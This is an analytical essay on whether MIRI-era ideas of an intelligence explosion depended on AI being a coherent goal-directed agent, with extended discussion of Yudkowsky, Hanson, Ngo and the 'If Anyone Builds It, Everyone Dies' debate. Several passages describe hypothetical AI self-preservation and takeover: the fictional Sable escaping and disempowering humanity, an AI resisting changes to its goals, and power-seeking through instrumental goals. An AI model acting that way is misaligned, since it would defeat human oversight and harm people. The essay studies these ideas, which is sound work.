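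A software intelligence explosion inside one company would make such a plot easier, because a few people could control far better AI than anyone else had. Wider access would weaken their monopoly but wouldn't remove the danger. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that as hacking abilities spread, smaller groups will be able to disrupt important computer systems at a critical moment, making some kinds of coup more plausible.

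In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) also include among the dangers highly destructive technologies and mechanisms that could lock in one set of values. They expect well-behaved superintelligence to solve some of these problems, but others will arrive before it does. Institutions would have to respond much faster than they were designed to, which would be difficult even if every AI did exactly what it was told.

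### Locality and the single maximizer

People may have pictured an intelligence explosion as a single maximizer because they expected it to be local. If one system ends up controlling the world, the future depends on that system's goals, and a theory of how one agent chooses is an obvious tool for studying it. If thousands of AIs belong to hundreds of owners, the outcome also depends on prices, laws, alliances and wars. Yudkowsky usually wrote about a single system undergoing the explosion, and he explained that he did so mostly because he expected returns large enough to produce one winner.

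But locality better explains why forecasters expected a single system than why they expected a maximizer. Omohundro's argument applies to any self-improving system with goals, so his chess machine would try to acquire more resources even if it had rivals. Hanson rejected locality but still used rational economic agents in his models. Someone who no longer expects a single winner could therefore expect many maximizers instead of one.

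Coherence also makes a single winner more likely. Yudkowsky's local scenario has coherent goals as one of its conditions, and an AI that aims to control the future has a stronger reason to keep its discoveries secret than a company that wants revenue. But a company could still pull far ahead with models that disagreed with one another, and its directors would then have to provide any unity the project had.

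## How closely the two beliefs were tied in practice

Yudkowsky's local scenario combined an intelligence explosion with an AI that keeps coherent goals as it spreads. He may not have derived either idea from the other, so we have to look at what he and his colleagues wrote. Most of the relevant documents come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under a different name. He first wanted it to build a superintelligence, but soon became more worried about the risks and changed its purpose.

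### The theses and the assumption behind them

In May 2013, MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* presented the organization's outlook as a consequence of five claims about "purely factual questions". Four are the theses Yudkowsky listed the same year. The first is the intelligence explosion, stated here only as a claim about returns. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that a capable mind could have almost any preferences. The third is the thesis of convergent instrumental goals, that most goals give an agent reason to gather resources, and the fourth is the complexity of human values. The fifth claim is that getting human values 90% right could lose almost all of their value, much as dialling nine of ten digits correctly doesn't reach someone 90% similar to the person you wanted.

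MIRI didn't offer any of these theses as evidence for another, and it cited different literature for each, such as Chalmers for the intelligence explosion and Omohundro for instrumental goals.

A remark further down is stronger evidence that MIRI kept the two beliefs apart. MIRI warned that an explosion might start with AIs that rewrite themselves using genetic algorithms, which make random changes to a program and keep the ones that do well on tests. This process doesn't preserve a set of preferences, so a safe AI might have to be smarter about changing itself than the simplest AI that could start an explosion. MIRI therefore couldn't have thought that an explosion required a coherent agent.

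MIRI did expect a connection in the other direction, from self-improvement to stable goals. It wrote that any AI smart enough to modify itself cleanly would tend to do so, whatever its designers intended. As in Omohundro's argument, the AI wouldn't need to have stable goals at the start.

However, the coherent-agent assumption is not one of the theses. The orthogonality thesis is only that agents with strange goals are possible. Yudkowsky defended it by arguing that if a system can work out how many paperclips each action would lead to, someone can connect its answers to a motor and get an agent that seeks paperclips. This doesn't show that anyone will build one. The thesis about instrumental goals covers "most utility functions", so it applies only to systems that have something like a utility function. MIRI defended the explosion as a claim about the world, but it mostly used the idea of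 a coherent agent to state its other claims. As a result, it is hard to find a passage where anyone derives one belief from the other, and a reader could absorb the coherent-agent assumption without ever seeing an argument for it.

### Preferences inside the explosion thesis

In his own statement of the explosion thesis, Yudkowsky first claims that an AI could become more capable very quickly by human standards. He then infers that people can't rely on noticing a dangerous AI and restraining it, and that the preferences of the first strongly self-improving AI could largely determine the future.

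Besides rapid growth, the last step of Yudkowsky's thesis requires one system to get far ahead and to have preferences that last long enough to shape what follows. If a company runs 100,000 copies of a model that takes up whatever task it receives, it isn't clear what "the preferences of the first AI" would refer to. Someone could accept every equation in the recent growth models and still reject this step.

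His conclusion about the first AI's preferences rested on all four theses together, but he called AI preferences a "quite different topic" from the returns he was studying. He said he had summarized the theses because readers who thought a fast-growing AI was bound to kill everyone might find it hard to think calmly about growth curves. In his view, whether it would be good or bad for an AI to gain great power depended strictly on its goals.

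MIRI's plan for avoiding disaster also relied on both ideas. It wanted a project to build a self-improving AI with stable, well-chosen goals before a less careful project built a sloppier one. The well-designed AI would use an intelligence explosion to become powerful enough to do good on a vast scale, but the plan would fail if the AI's goals changed along the way. An explosion and a coherent agent were therefore part of both the disaster MIRI feared and the solution it proposed, which gave its researchers a reason to think about the two ideas together even if neither implied the other.

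### A footnote about reward

Among these documents, a footnote in Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) comes closest to making the explosion depend on a particular kind of agent. The paper, written for MIRI, is about how hard it is to specify what people value. It uses "machine superoptimizer" instead of "superintelligence" because people associate intelligence with good qualities such as modesty and honesty. The term means a machine that is very capable of achieving its goals in many different environments, so whatever emerges from the explosion they describe pursues goals by definition.

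In the footnote, they said they meant a future AI with a utility function that assigns value to states of the world. They excluded the reinforcement-learning agents of their day, whose only goal was to maximize expected reward. Such an agent might take control of its own reward signal. They added that it might never become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware.

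The footnote makes the possibility of an explosion depend on the type of AI, but not on whether the AI is coherent. An agent that maximizes expected reward is an expected-utility maximizer, with reward as its utility. Muehlhauser and Helm thought such an agent lacked a model of itself and goals about the outside world. They also assumed that the AI would have to maintain its own hardware. In the loop that forecasters now study, a company maintains the hardware and uses reinforcement learning to make its models better at solving problems. Byrnes even expects superintelligence to be a kind of reinforcement-learning agent, which is nearly the opposite of what the footnote suggests.

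The main argument of Muehlhauser and Helm's paper shows more clearly how the two beliefs worked together. They imagine an unstoppable genie that announces it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe forever. If you tell it to maximize pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the same moment of bliss. If you tell it to minimize human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone.

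"Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics" traces the danger of its imagined genie to two properties, superpower and literalness. The superpower comes from the intelligence explosion, and the literalness comes from an exact utility function. Either would be much less frightening alone. You could switch off a literal but feeble genie, and a powerful one with common sense might do what you meant. The argument needs both properties, although neither is a reason to expect the other.

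Muehlhauser and Helm also point out that people's preferences are inconsistent. A machine with the goal of satisfying everyone's desires can't create a world that fits contradictory ones, so it might rewrite people's brains until all they want is to lie quietly on the ground. They thus expected that a utility function would exactly describe the machine's goals but not people's.

### Agents that trust their successors

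If an AI rewrites itself many times, even a tiny risk of damaging its goals each time adds up. MIRI wanted goals that would survive "a billion sequential self-modifications". If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goals, they would very probably survive a thousand changes, but a billion changes would corrupt them about a thousand times on average. For an even chance of surviving all billion, the risk per change would have to be below about 0.7 in a billion. Ordinary testing can't establish that a risk is that low, so MIRI's researchers turned to mathematical proof.

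MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on reasoning about agents smarter than oneself, which they called Vingean reflection. They used the intelligence explosion to introduce the problem. Once AI can improve itself, it may far surpass people, so the first version needs to reason reliably about later ones. It can't predict their actions in detail, because then it would already be as smart as they are, so it has to trust them in more general terms. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about Deep Blue, whose programmers could expect it to win without being able to predict its moves.

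One approach is for the agent to approve a successor only if it can prove that the successor will act well. The successor will act on its own proofs, so the agent needs to know that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem makes this difficult. Under this theorem, if a sufficiently strong mathematical system can prove "if this system can prove P, then P is true", it can also prove P. A system that could prove this sentence for every P could therefore prove everything, including falsehoods. So a consistent agent can't fully trust a successor that reasons with the same system the agent uses. It can trust one that uses a weaker system, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

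Fallenstein and Soares didn't think the usual theory of expected utility solved the problem. It requires comparing the consequences of each option, but an agent choosing a smarter successor can't work out in detail what the successor will do. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) later returned to agents that maximize expected utility and sketched basic results about when they would keep their properties over time. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle from Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

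This research is the strongest practical connection between the two beliefs. The prospect of an intelligence explosion motivated the researchers, and they studied idealized agents. But they were trying to find out how an agent could keep its goals through an explosion, which would have been less urgent if they had thought that any self-improving AI would do so from the beginning. They also didn't need to believe that an explosion required such an agent.

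### A common picture of intelligence

People may also hold two beliefs because both fit a more general picture. In 2018 Richard Ngo, who later debated Yudkowsky, described one such picture, "realism about rationality", on which intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in a short equation and prove things about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but nobody can write a simple formula for the fitness of a giraffe, because it depends on the whole animal and its surroundings.

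Ngo listed several ideas that seem natural to someone with this view, including that a simple and powerful theory can describe intelligence in general, that advanced AI will very likely be an agent, and that contradictory preferences are really bad even when nobody can exploit them. He didn't include an intelligence explosion, but the same view could encourage belief in one. If intelligence has a simple core, a few discoveries might produce an enormous gain, and a mind built around that core might behave much like the ideal agent in the theory.

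MIRI's researchers made both kinds of argument. In MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015), Soares suggests that there may be a short list of key insights behind general intelligence, since some key part of it evolved in the few million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged. In 2021 Yudkowsky told Ngo that the human brain is large but the coherence in it is simple, which is why people can think well about things their ancestors never encountered. One respondent disputed Ngo's diagnosis and placed the view of MIRI's circle closer to the comparison with fitness. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that a common picture explains why the same people held both beliefs.

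Ngo suggested that Yudkowsky had made a similar mistake about self-improvement and about consequentialism, the choice of actions by their results. In each case, Ngo thought, Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on a powerful abstraction and neglected how messy the world is. Yudkowsky replied that self-improvement and consequentialism were "very different notions". He saw little conceptual connection between them, except that both belonged to one coherent view of how minds work.

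Yudkowsky admitted to a mistake about self-improvement. When he argued with Hanson in 2008, he hadn't expected that people could make AI much more capable simply by using thousands of specialized chips. He compared himself to someone worrying about how to serve a million users when the company is about to fail because it can't hire enough programmers. His arguments about self-improvement might still be correct, but the gains from using more chips had come first. He also said he had always meant self-improvement to explain how a capable AI would go much further, not how AI would reach human level.

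Deep learning led Yudkowsky to change his mind about how AI would become capable, but he didn't become less confident about consequentialism. If he had derived his view of agents from his view of self-improvement, we would expect his confidence in consequentialism to have weakened too. The test is incomplete, because he still thought that a sufficiently smart AI would rapidly improve itself if people lost control of it.

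Readers may connect ideas more closely than their authors do. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separates the hypothesis that human-level AI will emerge suddenly from the hypothesis that its abilities will increase explosively after it emerges. People often discuss the two together, and Garfinkel thinks that failing to distinguish them has encouraged people to assume that each depends on the other. He considers sudden emergence the less likely of the two. The explosion and the coherent agent are a different pair of beliefs, but readers could easily have linked them in a similar way.

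Garfinkel also discussed with an online correspondent whether the classic arguments for AI risk were wrong or merely incomplete. He wrote that the arguments contain a mistaken premise if growth is unlikely to increase in a sudden, extreme and local way. The correspondent replied that orthogonality, instrumental goals and eventual rapid progress are all correct, and that any argument for AI risk needs all three. But he or she added that these don't show that AI will cause a catastrophe without further assumptions. Both treated speed and goals as separate parts of one argument.

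### The argument over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building a superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier complained that the book barely mentions the intelligence explosion, although the idea was, in her original wording, "load-bearing for everything that follows".

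Max Harms disagreed in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He went through an outline of the book's main points and asked which of them required an intelligence explosion. The first points are that superintelligence is possible, that AI minds are alien, and that nobody knows how to give them the right values. The next are that training for general competence gives AIs goals of their own, and that nearly any goal makes power useful. Harms concluded that none of these depends on how fast AI improves. He thought Collier must have had the following point in mind, that people get only one chance to make a superintelligence safe.

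The book's fictional scenario supports him. In it, a company called Galvanic runs an AI named Sable, which escapes and eventually disempowers humanity. Harms says that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately chose an AI that couldn't improve itself much, to show readers that the argument didn't require much self-improvement. Vaniver (2025), commenting on the review on LessWrong, points out that Sable considers rapid self-improvement but decides against it for now, because it hasn't solved its own alignment problem and so can't be sure that an improved version would have the same goals.

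In this story, having goals makes the AI slower to start an explosion. Chalmers similarly wrote that an AI might decline to build a successor that wouldn't serve its interests. An automated researcher with no lasting goals would not have that reason to hesitate. The coherent-agent assumption can therefore count against a rapid explosion, at least until the AI learns how to pass on its goals.

Collier replied under Harms's post that she had put her point in the most extreme way and that this wording wasn't accurate. She now argued only that the book's case requires "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and earlier systems. In the current version of her review, she refers to a fast takeoff instead of an intelligence explosion. She also reports that Yudkowsky denied relying on one, and says she still disagrees.

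Her narrower claim is no longer about AI that improves AI. A discontinuity could occur without an intelligence explosion if human engineers combined several new techniques in a single large training run. Sable gains its new abilities overnight in roughly this way, when Galvanic sets it to think for sixteen hours, although another commenter insisted that these abilities differed from those of earlier models only in degree. An explosion could also occur without a discontinuity, since progress with r slightly above 1 could accelerate for years without any sudden jump.

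The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether people could learn from failure. Harms compares the situation to deflecting an asteroid that astronomers have only just discovered. Engineers may know a lot about spacecraft, but they still get only one attempt. Collier answers that not every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. Takeover stories often involve new biological weapons or machines, and the biologists she consulted doubted that an AI could design these without many slow experiments. If she is right, people could catch some dangerous AIs and learn from them. This seems the better argument against near-certain doom, though it doesn't show that the risk is low. In either case, the speed of progress affects how much warning people get of whatever danger the AI's goals create.

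Collier's review also contains evidence that Yudkowsky's argument once relied more on the explosion. By her account, he argued in 2006 that an AI's values would change suddenly and drastically as it improved itself, which helped to explain why an AI that people had programmed by hand would end up with the wrong goals. In the 2025 book, the main explanation is that companies grow AIs through training that nobody fully understands. Yudkowsky and Soares no longer need the explosion to explain the wrong goals, because training can produce them first. The older argument connected the explosion to bad goals, but it gave no reason to think that an AI had to be coherent for an explosion to begin.

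### Who has held which belief

Yudkowsky has held both beliefs throughout the period these documents cover. Drexler accepted an explosion but expected an industry of AI services to produce it, with no central agent. Will MacAskill also takes the explosion seriously. In 2025 he wrote that his best guess was three to five years of progress in a single year once AI fully automates AI research, with a 10–20% chance of something much larger, and he called massive acceleration the key challenge. But he put the existential risk from AI at about 1–10%, far below Yudkowsky's near certainty, and favoured many partial remedies over relying entirely on a global halt.

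MacAskill's optimism about avoiding AI takeover doesn't mean he rejects the coherent-agent assumption. Someone could expect AIs to be perfectly coherent and still think that companies will probably give them acceptable goals, or will catch the ones with bad goals. His position is therefore that an intelligence explosion need not end in catastrophe, which differs from Drexler's view that an explosion doesn't require a coherent agent.

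Hanson comes closest to accepting coherent agents but not an intelligence explosion. He treated AIs as rational economic agents, partly because this made modelling easier, and he expected growth to settle at a much faster but steady rate, which is not an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. A purer version of this position would hold that training will produce coherent agents with lasting goals, but that r will stay below 1 and progress will slow. Neither the growth equations nor the theory of choice rules this out.

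Writers who clearly reject both beliefs are harder to find. A forum *Summary* of work by the philosopher David Thorstad reports that he considers the case for an explosion surprisingly thin, and Thornley has attacked the theorems used to argue that advanced AI would be coherent. A reader could accept both criticisms without contradiction. Ngo comes close to rejecting both beliefs. He thought Yudkowsky had overrated the importance of self-improvement and consequentialism, but he did not deny that either could eventually matter.

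### What recent models can tell us about the past

The recent growth models derive an explosion without assuming a coherent agent, but the earlier writers may still have relied on that assumption.

We can learn what Yudkowsky thought in 2008 only from documents of the time, not from Davidson's equations. The prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out among larger numbers, offers a parallel. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved it in 1896 using complex analysis, the calculus of complex numbers. About fifty years later, Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős showed that the theorem could be proved without complex analysis, but that didn't change how the 1896 proofs had worked.

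The models also support only the claim that an explosion doesn't require coherent agents. The reverse claim, that coherent agents don't require an explosion, needs other evidence. For example, Mazeika and colleagues found that larger language models had more consistent preferences, and these language models hadn't gone through an explosion.

Recent models might also leave agents out because the technology changed. Collier notes that Yudkowsky's early posts described hand-coded AIs, each with its own design. It is natural to describe such a program, if it rewrites its own code, as a single agent acting on itself. When a company trains a neural network, the computing power, the data and the researchers are separate and partly measurable, so they are natural terms for an equation. The recent models may therefore be better evidence that AI development has changed than that the older arguments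 never needed an agent.

This explanation fits the timing only if the relevant change was deep learning in general, not the success of chatbots. Davidson had built the basic version of his model in a spreadsheet by December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared. The older arguments also weren't limited to a program editing itself. Ord now defines recursive self-improvement broadly enough to include an AI that builds an entirely new system, but Yudkowsky already counted that in 2013, and even counted a population of AIs that builds a better chip factory.

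Another possible explanation is that growth equations leave out goals only because economists wrote them, just as a model of a factory leaves out its workers' life goals. But economists could model growth without goals long before 2023. In 1998, Hanson published equations for an economy in which computers run simulated human brains, and he found that it would double in size within months. Yudkowsky objected that the equations left out an agent smarter than any human and the possibility that it could invent still smarter ones.

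In 2010, Anders Sandberg reviewed the existing models of technological acceleration and found hardly any of an intelligence explosion. Building such a model seemed to him to require an understanding of superhuman minds in general, or at least some way to put limits on their abilities. This is good evidence that participants in the older debate considered the nature of the agent relevant to growth. The later models avoid the problem by measuring AI in units of human research work.

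The remaining possibility is that people have revised their accounts of what they used to believe. Once AI had improved so much without rewriting itself, anyone worried about AI had a reason to say that the explosion was never essential. Old arguments are also easy to reuse. For example, *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* defends the recent loss of confidence in a discontinuous takeoff, but argues that many of Yudkowsky's 2008 arguments were not mistaken and can also support other kinds of fast progress.

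Dated documents help guard against this. The remark that an explosion might start with AIs that don't preserve their preferences comes from 2013, and Yudkowsky had already described an early stage of drifting values in 2008. So the view that an explosion doesn't need a coherent agent at the start isn't recent.

The claim that AI could be dangerous without an intelligence explosion also predates the 2025 book. In *Four Background Claims*, Soares based MIRI's mission on the claims that general intelligence exists, that machines could have much more of it than people do, that such machines would shape the future, and that they wouldn't be beneficial by default. The four claims don't include an intelligence explosion. He lists an AI improving its own software as only one of several ways it could gain a decisive advantage, along with manipulating people, acquiring hardware and copying itself.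 He called the claim about shaping the future the most uncertain of the four.

His argument for the last claim, however, relies on something like a coherent agent. Soares describes an AI that predicts the results of its possible actions and carries out whichever plan leads to the future it ranks highest. If someone programs it to cure cancer, it might kidnap people for experiments and resist any attempt to change its goal. By 2015, MIRI could present its case without an intelligence explosion, but it still described the danger as coming from an agent that chooses among futures.
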